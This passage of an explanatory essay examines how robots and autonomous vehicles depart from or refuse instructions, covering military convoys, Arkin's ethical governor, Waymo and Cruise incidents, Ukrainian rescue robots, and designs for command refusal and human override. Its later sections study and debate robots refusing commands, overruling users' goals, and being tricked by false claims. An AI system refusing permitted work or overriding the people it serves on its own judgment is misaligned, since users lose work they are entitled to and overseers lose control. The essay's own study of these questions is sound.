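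The rules test is the easiest to give to a machine, because the machine only has to compare each option with a list. Testing effects requires predictions and a set of values, like the +10 and −20 in the earlier example. Testing circumstances requires a ranking of duties that can change from case to case. The gut check is meant to catch what the other tests miss, but it can't be written as a rule, so a machine without one depends on its designers having got the other tests right. The procedure also assumes that at least one option will pass. When none does, a soldier has to improvise, while a robot is stuck, like the one in Scheutz's chapter whose forbidden actions included everything it could do.

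### The man in front of the convoy

St Amant and colleagues apply these ideas to a supply convoy driving from Kuwait to bases in Iraq. Each segment has a lead vehicle with a human driver and a small crew, followed by four or five driverless trucks. The vehicles keep 25 metres apart. Insurgents on the route are known to cut into convoys, stop them by causing an accident, and then ambush them. The convoy therefore has orders to stop only in an emergency.

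In a small town, a young man steps into the road between two trucks. He may be trying to stop the convoy for an ambush, or he may just be crossing. The order's exception clause doesn't settle whether this is an emergency, and there are only a couple of seconds to decide.

In the version that St Amant and colleagues analyze, the driverless truck detects the man, hits him and then brakes to a halt. It reports the collision to the lead driver, the other trucks and the commander, and adds that it has detected no gunfire or explosions. The human driver, rather than the truck, then goes back to give aid.

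They hold people responsible for what the truck does if those people could have foreseen the moral implications of the robot's behavior, where such foresight was plausible, and could have considered alternatives that would have avoided a bad result. They trace responsibility to people in three kinds of role.

| Role | Who is in it | What they may have to answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | Those who plan and carry out the operation | Using the truck in conditions where it could foreseeably fail to detect someone |
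| Technical | Those who build or verify the robot | Its sensors, its brakes and the correctness of its decisions, and warning the commander of its limits |
| Protocol | Those who design procedures and training | Whether the crews understand the truck's reports and know how to respond |

Several people can share responsibility for one event. If the truck fails to detect the man because of a known weakness in its sensors, the commander may be responsible for sending it, or the engineers for not mentioning the weakness. If a sudden dust storm blinds the truck, nobody is responsible for the failure.

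St Amant and colleagues don't trace the strike itself, the event that most needs explaining, but we can apply their two conditions to it if we assume some figures. At 50 km/h, a truck that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. The man has stepped into a gap of 25 metres, so no exception clause could have saved him, and any responsibility lies with whoever chose the speed and spacing. At 30 km/h, the truck needs only about 11 metres and may be able to stop, so the definition of "emergency" matters. The engineers may be responsible if they coded it badly, and so may a commander who knew what the truck would treat as an emergency and sent it anyway.

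### Why the robot does not take the blame

St Amant and colleagues deny that the truck is a moral agent, and they expect no robot to be one in the foreseeable future. They are willing to suppose that a robot could choose between actions, represent some as wrong and explain its choice, but they say it would not care about any of this. They imagine a man called John who has a perfect record and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. People would worry about having John around, and punishing him might change his behavior without making him accountable in the usual sense.

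Their other argument is that blame must be directed at a particular individual. A robot accused of a bad act might be one of many exact copies. Engineers would want to update all the copies, although only one hit anybody, and this would amount to blaming the others for what they would have done. The robot might also have received new software since the act, or make its decisions on remote servers shared with other machines.

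I find the argument about caring the more convincing of the two, since courts can handle disputed identities. Experiments about a drone strike have found that denying robots are moral agents doesn't stop people from blaming them. But if robots aren't moral agents, blaming them leaves the question of human responsibility unanswered.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how a human officer takes responsibility. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same target, and Ramos gave permission to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A machine could transmit the same words, but nobody would regard the matter as closed. The episode is weaker evidence that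 humans judge better than machines, because Ramos had excellent information and still got it wrong, and he grants that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

When exceptions are written in advance, a person is responsible for the result. Responsibility is harder to assign when the robot finds an exception for itself, because perhaps nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Then either whoever decided to release a machine that could depart unpredictably from its instructions is responsible, or nobody is.

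### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out a design for armed robots that may refuse to fire in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. Its central component is an "ethical governor", which sits between the software that proposes a lethal action and the weapon. The governor lets the action through only if it passes two checks:

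- no prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement forbids it; and
- at least one explicit obligation, such as an order to engage a certain type of target, calls for it.

One of Arkin's scenarios comes from Afghanistan in 2006, when US forces saw Taliban fighters at a funeral and held their fire. A robot with orders to attack such fighters has an obligation to fire, but a prohibition on attacking a cemetery prevents it from doing so.

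A human operator can still override the refusal, but has to accept responsibility explicitly before the robot will fire. St Amant and colleagues quote Arkin as saying that the robot is then "off the hook regarding responsibility." Another component, the "responsibility advisor", shows the operator which constraint the shot would violate, so the override leaves a record of who made the decision and what that person knew.

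The governor can act only on what the robot perceives, so if the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the prohibition on attacking civilians will not block the shot.

### Holding fire and starting a rescue

The governor can stop the robot from acting, but the medic needs an exception that makes it act. Such an exception is harder to authorise, partly because duties to act can conflict. A robot can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, but when two duties to act conflict, as the duties to the Marine and to the hospital do, doing nothing fails both. The law partly reflects this difference. Its ban on attacking civilians applies even when compliance is difficult, while the duty to collect the wounded extends only to possible measures.

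Doubt also affects armed robots and rescue robots differently. An armed robot that can't tell whether a person is a fighter can hold its fire, but a rescue robot has to determine which situation it faces. Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A rescue robot that approached would help if the child were injured, waste time if the child were playing or hiding, and perhaps drive into an explosion if the child were planting a bomb.

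Holding back is not always safe. If the convoy truck brakes and the man is bait, the people in the lead vehicles may die. People may also die if a gun withholds fire while attackers close in on a field hospital. Exceptions that restrain a robot are easier to justify mainly because wrongly holding back usually does less harm than wrongly acting, so they lose that advantage when holding back would do as much harm or more.

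A designer could adapt Arkin's test for the medic, so that it leaves its route only if a written duty requires it and no prohibition forbids it. The result would depend on how the designer classified the delivery order. If "do not delay the medicine" were a prohibition, the robot would never stop for anyone. If the delivery were an ordinary task, the robot would stop for every wound that met the written description, however badly the hospital needed its cargo. Arkin's two checks work for weapons because a prohibition should always override an order to fire, but neither the Marine nor the patients should always come first.

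### The current rules

US policy on autonomous weapons is similarly restrictive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive doesn't authorize it to choose a different task.

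The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover an unarmed robot medic. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do apply outside combat. They keep personnel responsible for what AI systems do and require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the Future of Life Institute's declaration, they would allow a robot medic to divert under an approved exception.

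The directive's wording may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has separately drafted a law that would require human supervision, a means of intervening or ending an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. These measures strengthen the human override but do not specify when a robot should depart from an order.

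International rules are at an earlier stage. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to open a path towards a pact on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the conference did not produce a treaty mandate, as JURIST reported.

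In a transcript of the UN talks, Turkey's delegation says it understands the experts' text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a weapon could change its route or protect itself without asking if someone had approved this in advance. The talks concern weapons, however, so even a binding treaty might leave the rules for an unarmed robot medic unchanged, with the Geneva Convention governing the people who send it and no specific rule on when it may stop.

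## What do robots in use today do when their instructions stop fitting?

Almost no robot in service today would take up a new task because it came across someone in need. When its instructions stop fitting, a robot usually runs a fallback, such as pulling over or returning to base. Each fallback is itself a rule for exceptions, with a condition that triggers it and an action that replaces the task. People can get hurt if the condition is poorly defined or the action doesn't suit the place.

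### Stopping, pulling over, asking and going home

A driverless car that meets something it can't handle goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software detects a fault, finds no path that it rates as safe, or finds itself in conditions its engineers never approved, such as heavy snow.
2. If a person could settle the problem, the car sends a question and camera images to remote staff. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says that its staff only advise, for instance by confirming that a lane is open, and that the car still does the driving.
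3. If no useful answer comes, or the fault is serious, the car looks for a place out of traffic and pulls over.
4. If it can't reach one, it stops in its lane and the company sends someone to fetch it.

Engineers call the car's final, stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but the remaining risk depends on where the car stops. A stopped car is harmless to its passengers, but it may lead to deaths in a fire if it delays firefighters. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews, some by stopping in front of fire engines.

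Pulling over avoids this, but it requires the car to move, and moving can be the worst thing to do. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after one, so it set off again and dragged her about six metres. A California State Assembly paper records that Cruise later lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator. The rule was sensible, but it had no exception for when someone might be under the car, and applying one would have required the software to detect that she was there.

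Asking a person fails when many machines ask at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo had to take its cars off the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and the blackout produced so many requests that answers came late and cars sat in junctions waiting. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* instead attributes the withdrawal to cars that couldn't operate without working traffic signals. For the medic, the earlier calculation treated the chance that an answer comes in time as a fixed number *r*, but that chance falls when a large attack has produced many casualties and every robot is calling the same hospital.

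Drones that lose their radio link usually fly home. A typical small drone climbs to a preset height, flies straight to the point where it took off, and lands. This is safe only if the height clears every obstacle and the take-off point is still a good place to land, which it won't be if the operator launched from a moving boat. In war, a returning drone can also lead the enemy to its crew. Sometimes the software that should carry out the procedure fails. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault kept it from following its lost-link procedure. The operators regained control and brought it back.

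### Waymo's cars on the freeway

All of these fallbacks need the machine to notice that something is wrong. Waymo's trouble on freeways shows what happens when it doesn't.

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in California in November 2025. It had worked with the California Highway Patrol on protocols for these rides, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. By late May 2026, federal records listed 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In Phoenix, the cars had driven past signs marking the ramps as closed. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger whose car sped up among construction trucks and drove through cones, with police in pursuit. Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It resumed the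 service in late July with new software that included what it called "advanced scene recognition", according to Barmann's *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another met a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass and crews can work on the empty road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Workers were clearing crash debris (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). The Waymo car tried to pass in the fast lane, and when an officer swerved to block it, it tried to go around.

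California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman, called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department also cited the traffic break. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they may return. Waymo answered that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in every other market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

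Later that month, the company filed two recalls that each covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. According to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the filing on closed lanes lists eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has no repair for this problem yet, so it keeps the cars off freeways. This is also a fallback, applied to a fleet instead of a single car. Its drawbacks, longer trips and higher fares, are modest.

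None of the cars in these incidents disobeyed instructions. Each kept driving towards its destination when the closure should have made it stop or take another road. A policy of strict obedience would not have prevented these missed exceptions, because even a comply-or-stop robot needs to recognise when to stop.

The video doesn't show whether the car on Interstate 280 failed to identify the patrol cars, or identified them but had no rule for what they were doing. Barmann wonders whether a Waymo recognises police only when their lights are flashing, which would make it a fault of perception. Hogan suspects the fault was in the rules. A traffic break is an improvised order that appears in no list of signs and signals, but a human driver who has never seen one works out from the swerving police car not to overtake.

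By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab, who cautions that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles were driven on versions no longer in use. The figure is also a poor measure of how the cars handle exceptions, because a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count.

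Comparing incidents with rides doesn't help much either. At half a million rides a week, 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days come to about one in 260,000 rides, but most of those rides never went near a closed freeway lane. A more useful measure is the share of closures the cars handled correctly out of all those they met. Similarly, if a medic robot made a thousand deliveries and passed three casualties, the measure would be how many of those three it handled correctly.

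### When a police officer contradicts the traffic light

California's vehicle code tells drivers to obey traffic signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, or unless they have to disobey to avoid a collision or in another emergency. A driverless car is meant to behave the same way, putting an officer's gesture above the traffic light and both above its planned route.

Waymo's other recall shows how hard it is to apply even this short clause. One of its cars was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. The car had correctly recognised the exception but lacked a sound rule for when it ended. A person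 who loses sight of a traffic officer behind a bus assumes the officer is still there and still wants the traffic held. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280.

Hogan raises two harder cases. In the first, the person waving the car through a red light may not be a police officer. In the second, an officer directs the car down a road that leads onto a freeway, where it is not allowed to go. The November ban made the second case a real norm conflict in California. The car could stop and call its remote staff, but it would then block the detour that the officer was trying to keep clear.

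California avoids some of these problems by having a person, rather than the car, decide that an exception exists. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can notify manufacturers that an area is closed to driverless cars. Cars already inside must leave, and no others may enter. The car only has to compare its position with a map. This should work well for a large fire or a planned road closure, but it suits a traffic break poorly, because the closed stretch moves along the freeway with the patrol cars and the manoeuvre may end within minutes.

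Repairing one rule at a time has a mixed record. The July software did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update. The update may still have made a difference, since the fleet grew and drove more miles. But a stopped school bus, with its flashing red lights and sign, is among the most clearly marked exceptions on American roads, while a casualty beside a military road has no such markings.

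### Who steers the robots in Ukraine

The medic's story comes closest to daily practice in Ukraine. In 2025 and 2026, Ukrainian forces used ground robots to carry ammunition, food and water to forward positions and to bring back wounded soldiers, because small attack drones had made the last few kilometres too dangerous for crewed vehicles. People steer nearly all of these robots. The operator sits in a shelter, often kilometres away, and drives using the robot's video, sent over a radio or satellite link. A second crew may scout the route with an aerial drone. Some models can follow a series of map points or keep going through a short loss of signal, but people choose where they go and whom they carry.

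In November 2025, Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion described how a robot with an armoured capsule rescued a wounded soldier who had been stranded for 33 days. Several earlier attempts had failed. This robot hit a mine on the way and damaged a wheel. Its operators then faced a choice much like the medic's, whether to go on and perhaps lose the vehicle or turn back and leave the soldier. The operators, not the robot, decided to go on.

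If a Ukrainian supply robot came upon the Marine today, its operator would see the Marine on a screen and could ask a commander what to do. Most such robots are low carts without arms, so they couldn't apply traction to a broken leg, and a casualty would have to climb aboard or wait for someone to help. The realistic version of the story is therefore the one in which the robot unloads its cargo and carries the Marine, and the operator and commander would make that decision. The operator may miss the casualty, though, especially if the video is poor or the operator is watching several robots at once.

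When a robot loses its link to its operator, as often happens under enemy jamming, it follows its own rules. Its makers or its unit must choose in advance whether it will stop, drive back along the same track or continue to its destination, and the best choice depends on what it is carrying. If an empty cart stops, the army may lose the cart. A cart carrying a wounded soldier should keep moving towards the medics, because stopping would leave the soldier in the open under enemy drones. The choice is harder for a cart on its way to collect a casualty. Going back saves the vehicle but abandons the casualty, while driving on by map alone may take the vehicle into a minefield. Anyone who sets a single lost-link behaviour for all three journeys is also deciding what happens to the wounded, perhaps without realising it.

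### A delivery robot at a police line

Human control doesn't guarantee that a robot will treat an emergency correctly. In September 2022, police in Los Angeles closed the streets around Hollywood High School after a report of a shooting, which turned out to be false. A Serve Robotics food delivery robot rolled up to the police tape, someone at the scene lifted the tape, and the robot drove through. Serve said that a remote operator had made the decision, though film of the crossing spread widely as an example of a machine that put its delivery before everything else. Company policy made an exception for police incidents, which operators were supposed to route robots around, but according to Serve the operator took the lifted tape as permission to proceed, and so misjudged who was entitled to waive the exception.

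Hospitals also use delivery robots, mostly wheeled cabinets that carry meals, linen and medicines along corridors. If a patient has collapsed in the corridor, the robot typically stops or steers around them, as it would for a fallen chair. Because it does not distinguish a patient from other obstacles, it cannot be said to have decided to leave one, and the hospital relies on its staff to find the person. Robots designed to respond to a person in distress, such as the ALMI care robot, are still prototypes.

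### What machines already decide

Robotaxis already make some decisions about when to depart from their instructions, with no driver at the controls. Every day, thousands of them judge whether a closure cancels their route, whose hand signals to obey, and whether to stop or keep moving after a collision. They decide in seconds, usually before a remote worker has looked at the screen, and the Cruise case shows that a wrong decision can maim someone.

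No robotaxi on the road is meant to abandon its passenger's trip to carry a crash victim to hospital, and no supply robot in Ukraine is known to decide for itself which casualties to pick up. The pressure to build robots that could make such decisions comes mainly from jamming and the shortage of operators. An army that gives one operator ten robots, or sends robots where no signal reaches, will have to decide in advance what they should do about the wounded they pass.

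## How does a robot decide to refuse a command, and who can overrule it?

Deciding in advance what a robot should do means writing the decision into its software. Most published designs cover only the case where a person gives the robot a command and the robot works out whether to carry it out. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe one such design, which they built into a small humanoid robot at Tufts.

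### Five checks

The robot accepts a command to do some task X only if the command passes five checks:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate a norm?

Hardly anyone objects when a robot refuses because it can't do something. The last two checks are more contentious, but *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives examples of what might happen without them. A robot that didn't understand roles would follow any stranger who said "please follow me". A robot asked by a contractor for one more floor plank might rip a board off the neighbour's fence. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, by Briggs and Scheutz,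 adds the example of a care robot that leaves an elderly woman asleep on a park bench because a passing prankster told it to buy him a pizza.

Briggs and Scheutz express the last two checks as a rule of logic:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot (α) adopts the task (φ) as a goal if it is obliged to do it and has no permission to leave it undone. In the demonstration, the robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except for some tasks that only an administrator can order. It has permission to leave a task undone whenever the task might harm anyone, including the robot itself. Ackerman points out in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that this design reverses two of Asimov's laws, since Asimov's robots had to obey even at the risk of their own destruction. Ackerman also notes that the robot treats an action as acceptable unless it knows of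 a danger.

### "I will catch you"

In the demonstration, a Nao robot about 58 centimetres tall is on a table. It sits and stands on command. Then, while it is facing the edge, the person tells it to walk forward.

The robot has no record of any danger, so it adopts walking as a goal. Its walking routine switches on the sonar, which detects no surface ahead, and the attempt fails. The robot answers that it cannot walk because there is no support ahead, and it stores that fact. When the person repeats the command, the robot doesn't try to walk. One of its rules is that walking a metre with no support ahead may harm it, so it classes the action as unsafe and says so. The same table edge caused both refusals, the first because an attempt failed and the second because the action broke a norm.

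The person then says "I will catch you", and the robot says okay. At the next command, it walks off the table into the person's arms.

The rule about walking without support has an exception, and the promise satisfies it. The robot can no longer conclude that walking is unsafe, so it accepts the command, even though the table hasn't changed and the person hasn't claimed any new authority. This is useful because no designer could list in advance everything that might make a table edge safe. The person can also learn from the robot's explanation what is wrong, and so what kind of new information might help.

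The robot's weakness is that it trusts the promise without checking whether the person is honest or close enough to catch it. In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. Ackerman describes a similar demonstration in which a person tells the robot to walk into a wall, knowing that the wall isn't solid.

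Checking the speaker's rank would only partly solve this, because "I will catch you" is a claim about the world rather than an order. A local farmer may know better than a colonel whether the road ahead of a robot medic is clear of mines. It would be safer for the robot to require more evidence when the possible harm is greater. The Nao could at least use its camera to check whether someone's hands are in place to catch it.

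### The bag that may hold cigarettes

Briggs and Scheutz's robot considers what a person tells it to do, but not why. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) sets out five steps that include working out the person's plan. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies these steps to Mohammed, a care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes.

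1. Global objectives are the robot's standing goals. Here they are the physical and mental health of the people in the home.
2. Local objectives are what the person wants now. Mohammed wants to relax.
3. Plan recognition means working out how the person intends to get it. The robot knows of gum, meditation and cigarettes as ways to relax. It offers some gum that is already in the room, Mohammed insists on the bag, and the robot concludes that he wants to smoke.
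4. The consistency check compares this plan with the objectives. Smoking could make Mohammed's breathing worse, although a refusal could make his depression worse.
5. In mediation, the robot decides what to do about the conflict. It declines to fetch the bag and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The decision depends mostly on the third step, which is also the least reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot at first puts a 40 per cent chance on Mohammed wanting gum from the bag, 40 per cent on cigarettes and 20 per cent on his phone. His insistence rules out gum but fits the other two equally well, so the chance of cigarettes rises to two thirds. If the robot's model doesn't include the phone, a possibility Paster and colleagues raise, the robot becomes certain that he wants cigarettes. Leaving out the phone is the same fault as in Milli and colleagues' robots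 with missing features. The robot could ask Mohammed what he needs from the bag.

Paster and colleagues also admit that they assume Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health. He might prefer to smoke, in which case the robot would be overruling his goal. Under the five steps, designers must decide when that is acceptable. The steps also give no guidance for several users with conflicting objectives, who are common in care homes. Even explaining the refusal can cause a conflict, because a robot that mentions Mohammed's lungs in a shared lounge reveals his medical history.

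Mirsky and Stone want a guide robot to make the final decision in certain hazardous situations. It would stay where it is even if the handler said "hop up", the command that tells a stalled guide dog to move on. They add that the designers then become accountable for the consequences.

Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, divide rebellion into four stages: pre-rebellion, when the machine observes and assesses its situation; deliberation; execution; and post-rebellion, when it responds to people's reactions. A person may try to overrule the robot in the last stage. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, compared their five steps with these stages and found little overlap with execution and post-rebellion.

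### Which refusals can a person override?

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a robot check whether a command is feasible, safe, consistent with norms, and efficient, in that order. If the command fails a check, the robot refuses and gives its reason. The person can accept the refusal or try to override it, which makes the robot deliberate again. Whether the override succeeds depends on the reason for the refusal.

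| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not feasible | A robot can't make a sandwich because there is no food in the house | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A medical robot refuses a risky approach that the surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | An industrial robot refuses to endanger nearby workers | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | A robot taxi refuses to damage itself by driving off-road | In an emergency |
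| Unethical or antisocial | An assistant refuses to send phishing emails | Yes |
| Illegal | A robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | A cleaning robot leaves a spill to the robot scheduled to clean it | In an emergency |

Much of this is sensible, since a robot with an empty battery cannot work no matter who orders it to. Adults can usually accept risks to themselves, but nearby workers cannot consent to a risk that an operator imposes on them. For refusals based on norms, Slavkovik and colleagues argue that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to make a machine break a norm if they know the norm is being broken and assume liability.

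The rule for user safety is difficult to apply. In the surgical example, the surgeon is the user but the patient bears the risk. Slavkovik and colleagues also argue, earlier in the paper, that a person should not be able to overrule the robot when complying would directly cause serious harm to the user or anyone else. One of their examples is a robot guide dog that refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, but under the table's rule the blind handler could override that refusal. The two positions can be reconciled if an override counts only when the person knows what the danger is. A handler who says "go" without knowing about the car hasn't accepted the risk of being hit.

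The rule for illegal acts is harder to defend. Suppose a passenger in a hurry orders the taxi to make the U-turn, accepting liability, and the taxi hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the passenger, but never agreed to the risk. The order of the tests gives some protection, because a turn that visibly endangers a cyclist fails the safety test first, and the passenger can't override that. But this works only if the taxi detects the cyclist. Many traffic laws protect people whom the driver hasn't noticed, so refusing to break the law may be the only protection for a cyclist the sensors have missed.

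Phishing is a clearer failure. The emails put nobody in physical danger, so the robot's only ground for refusing is that sending them is wrong. According to the table, a fraudster could override the refusal by accepting liability, which means little to someone who doesn't expect to be caught. Like the workers near the industrial robot, the recipients can't consent.

Scheutz, in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, holds that robots should, in general, never do anything illegal. That seems too strict for a robot taxi carrying a seriously ill passenger to hospital along an empty street. A better rule would depend on who bears the harm. Users could waive rules meant to protect them, but not rules meant to protect other people, except perhaps in an emergency where the risk to others is small.

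In the case of Mohammed's bag, whether he can override the robot's refusal depends on how its reason is classified. He can override a refusal based on harm to his own lungs, but not one based on harm to other residents from the smoke. If the reason is the house rule, he can override the refusal by accepting responsibility. A manufacturer that wanted to prevent overrides could therefore have its robots cite danger to others whenever possible.

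### When to run the tests

Testing every command would slow a robot down, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three designs for deciding when to consider refusing.

A "deliberately non-compliant" robot refuses everything in a predefined set, such as requests for access to private information or any request made in an unsafe environment. This makes its refusals easy to justify, but the set won't fit every situation. A "predictably non-compliant" robot runs the tests only when something crosses a threshold, such as when the battery is low or the command would interrupt another task. The robot can also adjust to experience. For example, a car might refuse to let people drive at night after too many night-time accidents with human drivers. With "learnt non-compliance", the robot tests a random selection of commands and looks for patterns in the contexts, tasks and users that lead to refusals.

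The names are a little confusing because the robot with the fixed set is the easiest to predict. The learning design would suit a household robot that receives dozens of similar requests a day, but not the medic. If one delivery in 1,000 passes a casualty and the robot tests one delivery in 20, it will test one that passes a casualty about once in 20,000 deliveries. Thresholds are more promising, as long as someone has made "casualty in view" one of them.

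### Reasons from the robot, liability from the human

Slavkovik and colleagues want refusals and overrides to pass through two channels. In one, the robot justifies its refusal. It has to show why it could not have decided otherwise, which takes more than an explanation. If the task is infeasible, the robot reports what it tried and observed. If it refuses for safety reasons, it provides a safety analysis, and if it refuses for efficiency, it shows which of its other responsibilities came first. If it refuses because of a norm, it names the norm and the reason the norm exists.

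In the other channel, the human proves they have the authority to override the refusal and accepts liability. If the refusal is based on a norm, the human and the robot must also argue it out in a structured dialogue that has rules for when it ends.

This would have stopped the prankster in the park, who had no authority over the care robot. It works less well in emergencies. A taxi passenger with chest pain has no time to debate a U-turn and may accept any liability without thinking. Arkin's override for armed robots is quicker, but its operator is a trained soldier with an assigned role.

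A person can also change the robot's decision by giving it new information, as the promise to catch the Nao did. If the robot medic stops for the Marine and the hospital replies "drive on, we have a patient who will die within the hour", the message contains both an order and a fact. The fact alone might lead the robot to leave, in which case nobody has overridden it. This matters for liability because someone who overrides a robot accepts the risk knowingly, while someone who gives it false information may have made an honest mistake.

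### A record for the inquiry

If a refusal or an override ends badly, investigators need to know what the robot perceived, why it refused and who overruled it. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would log the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, so that investigators could find out why it made a wrong decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends storing both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's transcript. Investigators could then distinguish a reckless command from a misheard one.

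*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of an ethical black box into a draft open standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The draft includes fields for a text command, the robot's reply, and a decision with the reason for it, but all of these are optional, so a robot could meet the standard without recording why it refused a command.

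The draft requires the name of a person responsible for the robot but has no dedicated field for whoever authorised an override. A manufacturer could record that person in one of the fields the draft leaves free for manufacturers' own purposes. Without such a record, Slavkovik and colleagues' second channel is much less useful, because a person who accepted liability could later deny it. Investigators also have to secure the box quickly, since new records overwrite the oldest once it is full.

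The log is only part of the evidence. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident with a volunteer wearing an exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the recorder's data. If the Nao had fallen, its log could have shown that someone promised to catch it, but investigators would have had to ask people why nobody did.

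### The medic receives no command

Suppose the robot medic uses Briggs and Scheutz's five checks. The delivery order passes them all: the robot knows how to make the delivery, it is able to, it is free, the officer has the authority to order it, and the robot knows of no danger. The checks start only when somebody speaks to the robot. Nobody gives it a new command when it reaches the Marine, so it drives on without checking whether it should stop.

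If the Marine is conscious and calls for help, the checks start. If the robot knows how to apply traction and has suitable arms, the third check should then compare the Marine's request with the delivery. Slavkovik and colleagues complain that Briggs and Scheutz ignore the possibility that a robot has its own schedule. This is slightly unfair, since the third check is called "goal priority and timing", but Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 paper doesn't explain how to compare two tasks.

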